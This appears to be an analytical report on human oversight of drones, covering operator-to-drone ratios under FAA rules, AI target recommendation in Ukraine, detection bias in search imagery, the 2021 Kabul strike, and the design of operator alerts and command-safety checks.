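The Percepto figure is from The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023), and the Matternet figure is from DroneDJ (2023). Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* covers Sunflower Labs. All three articles rely on the companies' own announcements. The police figure is from Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content by the company that makes the drones.

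These legal maximums don't measure how many drones a person can oversee. Matternet first applied to fly three drones per pilot. Two years later it had permission for 20, an increase it attributes to data from its test site. DroneDJ points out that in a model by the consultancy McKinsey, the cost of a delivery falls to about $1.50 to $2 when one person oversees 20 drones. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to seek high ratios, whether or not the safety data support them.

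"Drones per pilot" can also refer to drones in the air or drones installed. Sunflower's limit is six drones in the air per pilot. Because each drone flies for at most eight hours a day, the company calculates that one pilot position can support at least 18 installed drones.

Police pilots each oversee fewer drones, and may still concentrate on one at a time. In Skydio's examples, a pilot sends out a second drone to replace one whose battery is running low, or starts on a new emergency call while the previous drone flies itself home. The Las Vegas approval came in September 2025, and the New York Power Authority received a similar one in January 2026. The FAA has since created a faster process for public safety agencies, and 12 more have received approval.

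Some operators oversee far fewer drones day to day than the highest approvals allow. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of Trevor Wischnewsky, who supervises deliveries for Flytrex near Dallas and watches ten drones at his busiest. He recalled bringing one back safely when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. His account gives a realistic idea of the job, but it can't show how he would cope if wind affected all ten drones at once.

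### The proposed Part 108 rule

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a set of rules, Part 108, to make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The rules would remove the one-drone limit for these flights. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would instead evaluate each proposal to fly several drones. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary, and would not need a pilot's certificate. Companies would also need procedures for losing contact with a drone.

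*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the FAA's proposal, reports that a company couldn't assign a coordinator more drones than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. This is more sensible than a fixed number of drones per person, because a number that works for deliveries could be reckless for lighting fires. How well the rule would protect people depends on how the FAA tests the emergency conditions. Proof that a coordinator can handle one failure at a time is little evidence that they could handle a storm, when several drones may fail at once.

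The proposal contains some fixed numbers, such as a limit of 100 aircraft for a company with a package delivery permit. That limit applies to the company's fleet and doesn't mean that one person may supervise all 100.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups warn that coordinators would have too little control because they would give high-level commands through automated systems and couldn't fly the drone directly. Giving a command such as "return" or "hold position" takes less time and skill than taking over the drone, so one person can supervise more drones. But if the automated system fails, the coordinator can't control the drone. Flytrex, by contrast, trains its pilots to take over a drone if they have to.

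Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA's Part 108 rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Until the rule takes effect, companies need waivers or exemptions to have one person oversee several drones.

### Fighter pilots and their drones

Military operators may have to supervise drones while under attack. The US Air Force has ordered two kinds of uncrewed jet, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will fly with its fighters, directed by a fighter pilot. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and that it isn't clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

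Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the service's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. He wants software to turn the information from many sensors into fairly simple decisions for the pilot, just as a phone hides its complexity behind a touchscreen.

Trevithick reports no measurements to support the warning, so it is evidence of the Air Force's worries, not of how many drones a pilot can direct. The capacity estimate suggests why the worry is reasonable. A drone that flies alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help takes up a seventh of a person's time, so one person can direct seven. A pilot who needs half their attention for their own aircraft can direct only three. A pilot who is evading a missile can direct none, so the drones must be able to continue safely or withdraw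 by themselves.

### Approving targets in Ukraine

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the war in Ukraine has made some human approval a formality. Its main example is Avengers, an AI platform that searches video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people check the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. The article raises the question of when tired analysts start to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can't properly assess, and states that this has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza.

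The worry is plausible, but the number of targets doesn't prove it. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each check takes two minutes, the total is 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks. If each takes ten seconds, one person could check them all in 33 hours, but the checks might be too quick to be useful. The article doesn't report how many people check the targets, how long they take or how many they reject.

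An army would need those figures to find out whether its reviewers actually check the targets. Even a rejection rate near zero is ambiguous, since it could mean that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking. Adding known false targets in training exercises would help to tell the two explanations apart.

According to the article, Ukraine also has an interceptor drone, Octopus, that can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.

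### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The version issued in January 2023 sets no maximum number of drones per operator and doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

The directive requires developers to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and place its commander and operator intended, it must stop or get further operator input before continuing. Most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

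The Cipher Brief notes that the 2023 version makes an exception for supervised systems that select and engage targets in time-critical defence, especially to protect bases, vehicles or ships against an attack by many weapons at once. An American equivalent of Octopus might qualify, depending on what it defended and whether an operator could stop it. The review that the White House has ordered could change any of these requirements.

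### Speed or approval

The Cipher Brief's case for faster autonomy is an opinion, but arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose 20 attack drones will reach a power station in 100 seconds, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check and approve each interception. The operator can approve six before the rest arrive. Four operators could handle all 20, but a country under regular attack would need four on duty at every site. A system that fires by itself under rules people set beforehand may well save lives.

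The article also bases its argument on the danger to operators and the shortage of personnel. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. This is a strong argument for moving operators away from the front, but a weaker one for removing the need for their approval, because an operator can approve a target from a safe distance as long as the link works. Ukraine's defence minister first wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wants full autonomy.

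The case for human approval is strongest when the operator has time to assess the target and a mistake would kill people. A person may know that a building has become a shelter, or may ask for another look at a vehicle. Time does not guarantee a correct decision. In the 2021 Kabul strike, American forces killed ten civilians after hours of surveillance. But an operator with a few seconds and a long queue is unlikely to improve on the software's decision.

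The Cipher Brief would keep a human in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions and use supervised autonomy against fast attacks. That seems a reasonable division, although "fast" needs a careful definition. An air-defence crew can't slow down incoming drones, but a commander selecting targets on the ground can often choose to slow down and strike only as many as the staff have properly checked. The delay may leave an enemy gun free to kill soldiers, but a long list of targets from Avengers doesn't by itself make every strike urgent.

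## Does human review reduce bias or add to it?

Human review can reduce bias or add to it. A reviewer who searches a frame that the model marked as empty may find a motionless person it missed, but a reviewer who expects victims to be standing may miss the same person. Bias is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because each decision can look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone counts the errors for each group or condition.

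### Where the bias comes from

Some bias comes from unrepresentative data. *Deep Learning-based Human Detection for UAVs with Optical and Infrared Cameras* (2020), which had funding from Switzerland's air rescue organisation, lists 34,022 labelled people in its optical images. Of these, 32,951 were upright, 563 were sitting and only 508, or 1.5%, were lying down. Injured people are often lying down, so a model trained on these images would have few examples of the people rescuers most need to find. Four recordings with "roof" in their names supplied 89% of the labelled people, none of whom were lying down. In the field recordings, 14% were lying down.

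Annotators can add bias by labelling what they expect to see. Someone who has spent the morning drawing boxes round hikers on a path may mistake a person curled up under a tree for a rock. The model then learns to ignore similar figures.

Operators can add bias even when the data and labels are sound, because they have to interpret what the model has detected. A detector may correctly mark a man and a container, but the man could be fetching water or loading a bomb. The operator may see one or the other depending on what they have already heard about the place.

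### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 90% of the people in a test are in open ground, where the model's recall is 90%, and 10% are under trees, where its recall is 70%. Then

overall recall = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

Average recall is only two percentage points lower than recall on open ground, yet the model misses people three times as often under trees as in the open. Even if recall under trees fell to 50%, the average would still be 86%.

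Biased labels can hide a gap in recall even from someone who checks each group separately. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a test are under trees, and the model finds 70 of them, compared with 90% of everyone else. If the annotators overlooked 20 of the 30 people the model missed, because the same branches hid them, the test counts only 80 people under trees. Measured recall for that group is then 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2.5 even though the model has not improved.

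### Auditing each group and condition

The surest way for an agency to know who is in a drone image is to place volunteers or dummies and record each one's position, posture, clothing and cover before takeoff. For *Archangel* (2022), a drone circled standing, kneeling and prone mannequins at set altitudes, so an auditor can compare postures at the same altitude. An auditor can make a similar comparison by cover using the ten visibility labels that Russell Bernal and colleagues added to their images.

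Sorting people into groups afterwards is much less reliable. In *UAV-Human* (2021), models classifying people in drone images got gender right about 75% of the time and the colour of upper clothing only 44% to 50% of the time. Some datasets also leave out details that a person could have recorded. *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (2024) describes a dataset that includes varied postures but doesn't label them, so nobody can compare recall by posture without labelling the images again.

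The auditor then calculates recall for each group. The auditor can't do the same for false alarms, because a log that the model labels as a swimmer doesn't belong to any group of people, but can instead report false alarms per frame for forest, riverbank and open ground.

Comparisons should keep other conditions as similar as possible. If most volunteers in dark clothes took part at dusk and most in bright clothes at noon, a gap between the two groups may be due to the light rather than the clothes. Choosing the comparisons in advance also helps. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent gap by chance, even if the model has no real ones.

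Small groups need wide uncertainty ranges. Here are the approximate 95% ranges for two audits in which the model's measured recall is 90% in open ground and 70% under trees:

| People in the audit | Range for open ground | Range under trees |
|---|---|---|
| 90 in open ground, 10 under trees | 82% to 95% | 40% to 89% |
| 900 in open ground, 100 under trees | 88% to 92% | 60% to 78% |

In the smaller audit, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to about 50 points, so the agency cannot tell whether there is a bias. To measure recall under trees to within five points, it would need about 320 people there. Placing extra volunteers under trees makes more sense than waiting for them to turn up in a general sample.

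These ranges assume that each person is a separate test. The 508 labels of people lying down in the Swiss images came from only six recordings, and many probably show the same few volunteers in successive frames. Treating them as 508 separate people would make the range far too narrow. A better method is to draw whole recordings at random, allowing repeats, then recalculate recall for each draw and see how much it varies. With six recordings the result will be rough, but it will show that the evidence is limited.

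### Differences measured from the air

The clearest aerial evidence concerns people who are hard to see against the ground. The detector Venkat and Anjali tested was far less likely to pick out someone keeping still in earth-coloured clothes than someone walking. Their comparison doesn't separate movement from clothing, so it can't show how much each contributed.

People's recall also varies between places when they search without a model. In the Croatian search experiment, unaided participants' recall was 22 points higher at Stolac than at Popovo polje, where some people's clothes blended in with the ground. With the model's boxes on the photographs, recall was 9 points lower at Stolac than at Popovo polje. The gap shrank partly because participants did worse at Stolac, so the smaller gap alone doesn't show that bias fell. An audit should report recall for every group as well as the gap,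 because an agency can close the gap by performing equally badly for everyone.

### Skin tone, age and gender

The evidence on skin tone, age and gender comes from ground-level pictures, mostly of streets. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor how much of each pedestrian was hidden explained the difference.

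*FACET* (2023) found a similar pattern with a ten-point scale of perceived skin tone. The detector's recall was highest for people with the lightest skin and lowest for people with the two darkest tones. The gap was widest when the test required a tightly fitting box. A tight fit matters less on a search, where a loose box is enough to send someone to look, but recall was also lowest for people with the darkest skin under the looser standard.

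Later work makes the pattern less certain. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the FACET pictures but left out any that showed people with different skin tone labels. On the remaining pictures, its model did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The choice of pictures may have reversed the result, although using a different model could also have contributed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found similar average miss rates for people with light and dark skin.

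The evidence on children is more consistent. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 leading detectors he tested missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* puts the average gap at about 20% and notes that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes. This finding seems the most likely to apply to drones, since a child seen from 100 metres covers even fewer pixels than an adult.

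Neither study found a clear gender gap on average. But at night, seven of the eight detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed significantly more women than men on one dataset. Auditors who checked gender and lighting separately could have overlooked this gap.

Thermal cameras record heat, so visible skin tone should matter less to a thermal detector. Clothing could still matter, because a thick jacket traps heat and makes its wearer look more like the ground. These are predictions from how the cameras work, and an agency should test them before assuming that thermal images are fairer.

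### Which remedies can find the people the model misses?

If the model rarely finds people lying under trees, engineers can narrow the gap by filming more of them in varied places, labeling them and retraining. Wilson and colleagues also studied reweighting, which needs no new footage and makes errors on some examples count for more during training. But reweighting can't add variety that the pictures lack. In the Swiss images, engineers would have to count each person lying down about 65 times to match the total weight of the upright people, and the labels for people lying down would still come from six recordings.

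Having several annotators label each image independently helps when a person is visible but one annotator overlooks them. If each of two annotators misses 20% of the people under trees, together they miss only 4%, provided they don't share a bias. The extra labels don't raise the model's recall until engineers retrain it. They may even make the gap in recall look worse at first, because the test set now includes people whom everyone had missed.

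Reviewing live alerts can't close a gap between groups in how often the drone misses people, because the missed people trigger no alerts. It can widen the gap if the reviewer wrongly rejects more true detections in one group than in another. The table continues the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Recall in open ground | Recall under trees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
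| Reviewer rejects 5% of true detections everywhere | 85.5% | 66.5% | 19 points |
| Reviewer rejects 5% in open ground and 15% under trees | 85.5% | 59.5% | 26 points |
| The reviewer with the 26-point gap also finds half of the people the model missed under trees | 85.5% | 74.5% | 11 points |

The last arrangement helps because the reviewer searches images that triggered no alert, focusing on those where the model is weakest. It requires an audit first to identify where the model is weak.

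A reviewer who sees one alert at a time also has trouble noticing bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, points out that judging whether decisions are biased requires knowing the true outcome. The operator of a search drone often doesn't learn that outcome until the search is over, if at all. Live review is more useful when a model raises more false alarms in some places than in others. If the model keeps mistaking the rocks in one valley for people, a reviewer can reject those alerts before ground teams are sent to check them.

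### Gaps before and after human correction

Measurements of gaps between groups before and after human correction come from fields other than drones. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who worked with an AI system that recommends job candidates. On a gender-fairness score where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 after recruiters chose whom to contact from those recommendations, and 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand instead.

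Human oversight therefore reduced the gap, but it stayed wider than in an ordinary manual search. The fairest results may have come from recruiters who looked through the recommendations and then searched by hand, much as a drone operator might check the alerts and then search the other images. The comparison is limited because the fairness score describes who reached a shortlist, whereas recall in a drone search can be checked against what was actually there.

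People can also absorb a model's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The participants had anchored on the score, meaning they started from it and adjusted too little. This is a reason to have drone reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's confidence, at least on a sample of pictures. Comparing their judgements before and after they see it would show whether it shifts them more for some groups or places than for others.

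### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Drone video can mislead people even when no model is involved. On 29 August 2021, American forces fired a missile from a Reaper drone at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

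The official review of the 29 August 2021 strike that caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan attributes the mistake to human judgement, not to a recognition model. The review is classified, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives its conclusions. Lieutenant General Sami Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved. He found that they sincerely believed the car they targeted was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants over eight hours. He found no violation of law, and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias.

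*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) describes confirmation bias as the tendency to read all evidence as support for what one already believes, even when the evidence is neutral or contradicts it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) gives examples from a separate US Central Command investigation, using 66 partly redacted pages that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table combines these examples with other accounts of the day of the strike.

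| What the analysts saw | How they read it | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a building and a computer bag changing hands | A visit to an Islamic State compound, and a bag like the one in the airport bombing | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| Many stops around the city | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | He was running errands and driving colleagues |
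| Men carefully loading containers | Explosives | They were probably loading water |
| Someone shutting a courtyard gate behind the car | Part of the attack plan | Ahmadi had come home |

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that these were unremarkable things to see in Kabul, where white Corollas were everywhere and Ahmadi's own home had an unreliable water supply. Probability theory makes the same objection more precise. An observation should change the odds of a threat only by how much likelier it is from an attacker than from a harmless person:

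new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if a threat ÷ chance if harmless)

Suppose a car has a 1% chance of being a threat, and analysts make five independent observations, each 1.1 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless driver. The chance rises to only 1.6%. If the analysts treat each observation as three times as likely to come from an attacker, they get 71%. These numbers are invented, and the intelligence in Kabul justified a higher starting point, but analysts who overrate weak evidence in this way can become very confident over eight hours.

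The intelligence had some basis. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from where Ahmadi had first stopped. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told reporters that the mistake was probably linking the intelligence to that particular house and car. Once the analysts had made that link, further watching reinforced the error. Their agreement was weak confirmation because they had all started from the same theory.

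Better pictures and communication might still have helped. Margulies notes that the review found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. The teams operating the aircraft could add context only through a text chat with the strike cell, the group deciding whether to fire. People who carefully studied the footage afterwards found a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but they had time to replay it and knew what to look for. Software that detects people might have flagged the child, but it couldn't have identified Ahmadi as an aid worker.

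Even an accurate later review did not immediately change the official account. Khan reports that analysts reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Later that day, Central Command said it had no indications of civilian casualties.

### Would a dissenting reviewer have helped?

Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell to question its conclusions, a practice known as red-teaming. In the Associated Press's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), he describes this person asking "what is it exactly that we're looking at?" and pointing out that the activity could be harmless.

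The surveillance at Kabul lasted eight hours, which left time for this. After each stop, a dissenter could have asked what an aid worker would have done differently, and the answer would often have been "nothing". But doubt alone might not have been enough. According to the NZ Herald, commanders didn't know that one of the compounds where men handled the containers was the aid organisation's headquarters, and a dissenter with the same video and reports wouldn't have known either. The strike team also feared losing the car, so it might have heard the objection and fired anyway. An official familiar with the review told Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike.

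To be independent in practice, the dissenter would need to look at the raw video before hearing the team's theory, check other sources for who owns a building, and be able to delay a strike when time allows. But a dissenter who objects to every strike soon loses influence, and a delay could let a real attacker through.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022, adopted the idea on a larger scale. It directed combatant commands to develop red-teaming procedures and called for training against cognitive bias and standard terms for levels of certainty, so that "possible" would mean the same to an analyst and a commander. Implementation has gone badly. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 but had fully completed none by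 the end of that fiscal year. After officials proposed major changes to the plan, many specialist staff left or moved to other work.

Said's recommendation and the plan make a reasonable case for red-teaming, but a single strike can't show how often a dissenter would prevent a mistake. Trainers could measure this in an exercise by staging drone footage of harmless and threatening vehicles, giving every team the same alarming tip, and assigning a dissenter to half of the teams at random. They would then count the harmless vehicles each team chose to strike and the real threats it let go. If dissenters reduced both errors, they would be improving the team's judgement. If wrong strikes fell but missed threats rose by a similar amount, the dissenters might only be making the teams more cautious, which commanders could achieve more simply by demanding stronger evidence before every strike.

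## Which controls and displays help people intervene well?

How well a person corrects a drone also depends on their screen and controls. In Kabul, the drone crews could add context only through a text chat. An operator on a river search may have less than a minute to answer a query, so the relevant facts should be in one place and each button should do what the operator expects.

### What a query should contain

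The image should show enough of the surroundings for the operator to interpret it. An orange blob in a tight crop could be a life jacket or a buoy, but a wider view may show the chain anchoring the buoy. The operator also needs to know what triggered the request for help. If it was unfamiliar snow, they should study the whole frame, and if two drones reported different positions, they should check the map. The display should also show the time left, the available actions, and what the drone will do if nobody responds.

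Here are two hypothetical alerts for the same sighting on a river search:

| | Poor alert | Better alert |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A tight crop with no time or place | The crop, the full frame and a short clip, marked on the map and labelled "12 seconds old" |
| Reason | "Object detected: 0.43" | "Possible person. Few training images show snow." |
| Time left | Not given | "Drone 3 can circle for 4 minutes before it must fly home." |
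| Actions | "OK" and "Cancel" | "Person: follow", "Not a person: resume search", "Unclear: fly lower and film again" |
| No answer | The alert disappears | "At 14:32, Drone 3 will resume its search, save the pictures and mark the sighting as unchecked." |

An "OK" button on a victim-detection alert is dangerous because an operator may press it just to clear the screen, while the software records it as confirmation of a victim. Operators also need an "Unclear" button, because without one they have to guess. An alert is better without a confidence score, at least until the operator has answered, because people can anchor on the score.

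The age of the picture matters because the scene may have changed. In a current of 1.5 metres per second, someone in a 40-second-old picture has drifted 60 metres. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied a similar problem. Their 33 participants watched video simulations of a ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone scouted ahead. The drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors half the time. These conflicts made participants more likely to take over, but not significantly slower to decide.

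Participants still valued the drone's view. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views and letting the operator replay what the drone filmed. Both suggestions are sensible, but they came out of the experiment and still need to be tested.

### Do explanations help?

Researchers call an automated system transparent if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies that compared more and less transparent displays. Their search ended in January 2021. About half of the studies were military, and many of those involved drones. The effects depended on the person's job:

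| Job | Studies | Performance | Awareness of the situation | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the system's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies, no effect in another; mixed effects on speed | Only one study, with mixed results | No change |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower |
| Only watching | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

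The three studies in the first row tested tasks closest to answering a drone's queries. In them, people became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload, and in one of them the extra text seems to have been the cause.

In two of the supervision studies, which involved several drones, participants understood the situation better and reported less workload when they could see the drones' past and planned routes or received messages about what the drones could still do by themselves. They also started evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the objects they were looking for. But in another study with several unmanned vehicles, people took longer to answer the system's proposals when the display explained more.

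These results are better evidence that transparency can help than of how much it helps. Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics so differently.

Where the explanation appears may also matter. In nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators responded faster and reported less workload when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled. In a later experiment, where separate displays explained a system that ran the whole plant, operators became worse at noticing when something went wrong. The automation had also changed, so the layout may not be the only cause. These results are still a good reason to put the drone's explanation beside the picture instead of on a second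 screen.

A team that wants to know whether its display helps should ask operators factual questions, because people can feel well informed without being so. In one study in the review, transparency improved awareness when the researchers tested it with questions, but not when participants rated themselves. *FleetScape* (2026) used such questions to evaluate a mixed-reality display for supervising a fleet of drones. During pauses in the task, six expert pilots had to say how many drones had stopped and how many would probably stop within the next minute. A study this small can identify problems with a display but can't measure its benefit precisely.

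### When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

Explanations can also make people less careful. In one study in the review, airline pilots checked a system's proposed diversions less when the display was more transparent. This saves time when the proposals are right but could let a wrong one through, although none of the studies found that transparency made decisions less accurate.

The danger is greatest if an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of a drone's correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Adding explanations raises these figures to 90% and 40%. The operator's share of correct decisions then depends on how often the drone is right:

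| Drone's advice is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 80% | 87% |
| 50% of the time | 80% | 75% |

With these numbers, explanations help only if the drone is right more than two thirds of the time. A display that did well in clear-weather trials could therefore do harm in fog.

An explanation is probably safer if the operator can check it against the picture. "Orange object, no head or arms visible" gives the operator a reason to doubt the sighting, but "strong match with known swimmers" only encourages them to agree. Tests should include wrong advice with convincing explanations and count how often operators accept it.

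### Treating a command as a request

Operators can give bad commands too, for example by sending a drone towards a hillside they can't see. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, therefore propose that a drone should treat each command as a request. The operator can speak, gesture or press a button. If they say "go right", the drone follows these steps:

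1. It interprets the command, and ignores it if its confidence in the interpretation is too low.
2. It plans a small movement, such as 1 metre sideways, within a limited space around its current position.
3. It predicts the path and checks its distance from the terrain and from other drones' predicted paths. It also checks the limits on speed, altitude and airspace, and whether its position and map data are reliable enough.
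4. If the path is unsafe, it shortens the movement until it is safe, or refuses if no safe version exists.
5. It keeps checking as it moves, and stops and hovers if it is about to break a limit.

The drone faces the operator, so the command "right" moves it to the operator's right, which is the drone's own left. Moving in small steps suits work such as positioning a medical package, but sending a drone 200 metres upstream would need a different kind of command.

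Nelson and colleagues tested a prototype in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. When they added obstacles, the drone stopped or shortened its movement. They report no success rates, and their model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or radio delays.

The terrain check is a particular concern because it depends on an accurate map and position. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), which combined simulation with field tests, found that GPS drift, hidden terrain and misaligned sensors are difficult to reproduce in simulation alone. A drone that passes the check in a laboratory could still misjudge its distance from a real hillside.

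### Blocking a correct command

Adding checks stops more dangerous commands but also blocks more safe ones. If a command has to pass six independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 2% of safe commands, together they will block about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶).

Blocking an operator's command is most dangerous in an emergency. For example, an operator might see a cable that isn't on the map and tell the drone to go back, but the drone rejects the command because its position data has become unreliable. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated tests in which an autopilot failed to recognise that a person had intervened, and the two competed for control. The paper compares this with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software misjudged the aircraft's angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

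A drone should tell the operator which check failed and offer the nearest safe alternative. It could also distinguish evidence of danger from missing information. Refusing to fly into a known cliff makes sense, but if the drone is only unsure of its position, a trained pilot should probably be able to overrule it. The design by Nelson and colleagues doesn't include such an override. "Stop" should need less confidence than "go forward", because stopping by mistake usually wastes only a few seconds.

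Tests of these checks need to count the safe commands they block as well as the dangerous ones. If a test counted only the dangerous ones, a drone that refused every command would get a perfect score.

### Steering by pointing

Gestures could let a firefighter redirect a drone without looking down at a tablet. Pandey and colleagues report 80% accuracy for their gesture system, measured on 10,006 frames of drone video showing eight people giving marshalling signals. The system classified each frame as pointing left, pointing right or neither. Because 87% of the frames showed neither, a program that always answered "neither" would have scored higher.

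When people were pointing, the system was right in 75% of frames using the colour image and 82% using depth (the distance to each part of the scene). It also produced a left or right command in 17% to 19% of the frames where nobody was pointing. On a search, these false commands could turn the drone away from its route.

In simulated fog with 10 metres of visibility, accuracy was 77% with depth and 24% with the colour image. This gap is probably overstated, because the researchers estimated depth from the clear images before adding the fog. When they also simulated the people and the depth camera, accuracy was 55% with depth and 43% with colour.

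The colour version's failures in fog were also less dangerous. It usually failed to detect the person and gave no command, so it produced false commands in 1% of the frames where the person wasn't pointing, compared with 18% for the depth version.

Retraining on real people raised accuracy to 99% in clear air, on people who weren't in the training data. But that training data contained no fog, and accuracy was 1% when visibility was 10 metres. A rescue team would therefore need to train and test the system in the weather the team expects.

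Recognising a gesture is only one step towards a successful search. The drone has to be within about 12 metres to read the gesture, the rescuer has to point in a useful direction, and the drone then has to turn by the right amount and find the victim with its camera. In six simulated flights, a version of the system trained on simulated people gave its command within 0.7 seconds of each gesture change, and the drone began turning within 1.3 seconds. Pandey and colleagues didn't fly a physical drone or measure whether gestures helped anyone find victims sooner.

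### Testing with deliberate mistakes

In spring 2023, a research drone left its route and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot had not set what the drone should do when it reached its geofence, the virtual boundary of the flight area, and had left the throttle slightly too high. The pilot then lost track of the drone's path and reacted late. Chambers and colleagues, who were flying the drone, argue that blaming the pilot would be short-sighted because a good design should allow for ordinary mistakes.

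Their HIFuzz method looks for such weaknesses by fuzzing, which means giving a system many varied inputs to see which cause trouble. The inputs are human actions, such as moving the throttle, changing the flight mode or cutting the motors at an awkward moment. A program first carried out these actions in 700 simulated flights. The researchers then picked 29 cases that looked abnormal or unusual, and two researchers repeated them with a real hand controller and a simulated drone. Reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. This share does not estimate how often flights go wrong, because the researchers selected for unusual cases.

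In three of the tests, the pilot pressed the switch that cuts the motors. One drone landed immediately, as intended. Another flew home, and the third counteracted the pilot's commands and crashed.

Five of the 29 cases involved incorrect stick positions. The autopilot required the throttle to be fully down before take-off, but a pilot who took over in the air needed it in the middle to avoid a crash. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off, often while watching several drones, and frequently left it slightly off-centre. The researchers decided a reminder wouldn't be enough for pilots who were already overloaded. They changed the software to let the drone take off with the throttle in the middle, and added a warning if it was anywhere else after take-off.

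Testers followed a phone app's instructions on which action to take and when, so the tests show what can happen after a mistake, but not how often people make one or how well they recover.

A correct command can also fail because of its timing. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) simulated a pilot switching a drone to a mode that should make it hover, at different moments during take-off. The drone failed to respond properly in all 20 runs when the switch came within the first second, in 65% of runs between one and five seconds, and in none after that. The failures between one and five seconds all happened while the autopilot was still in a particular flight mode, which the pilot might not have noticed.

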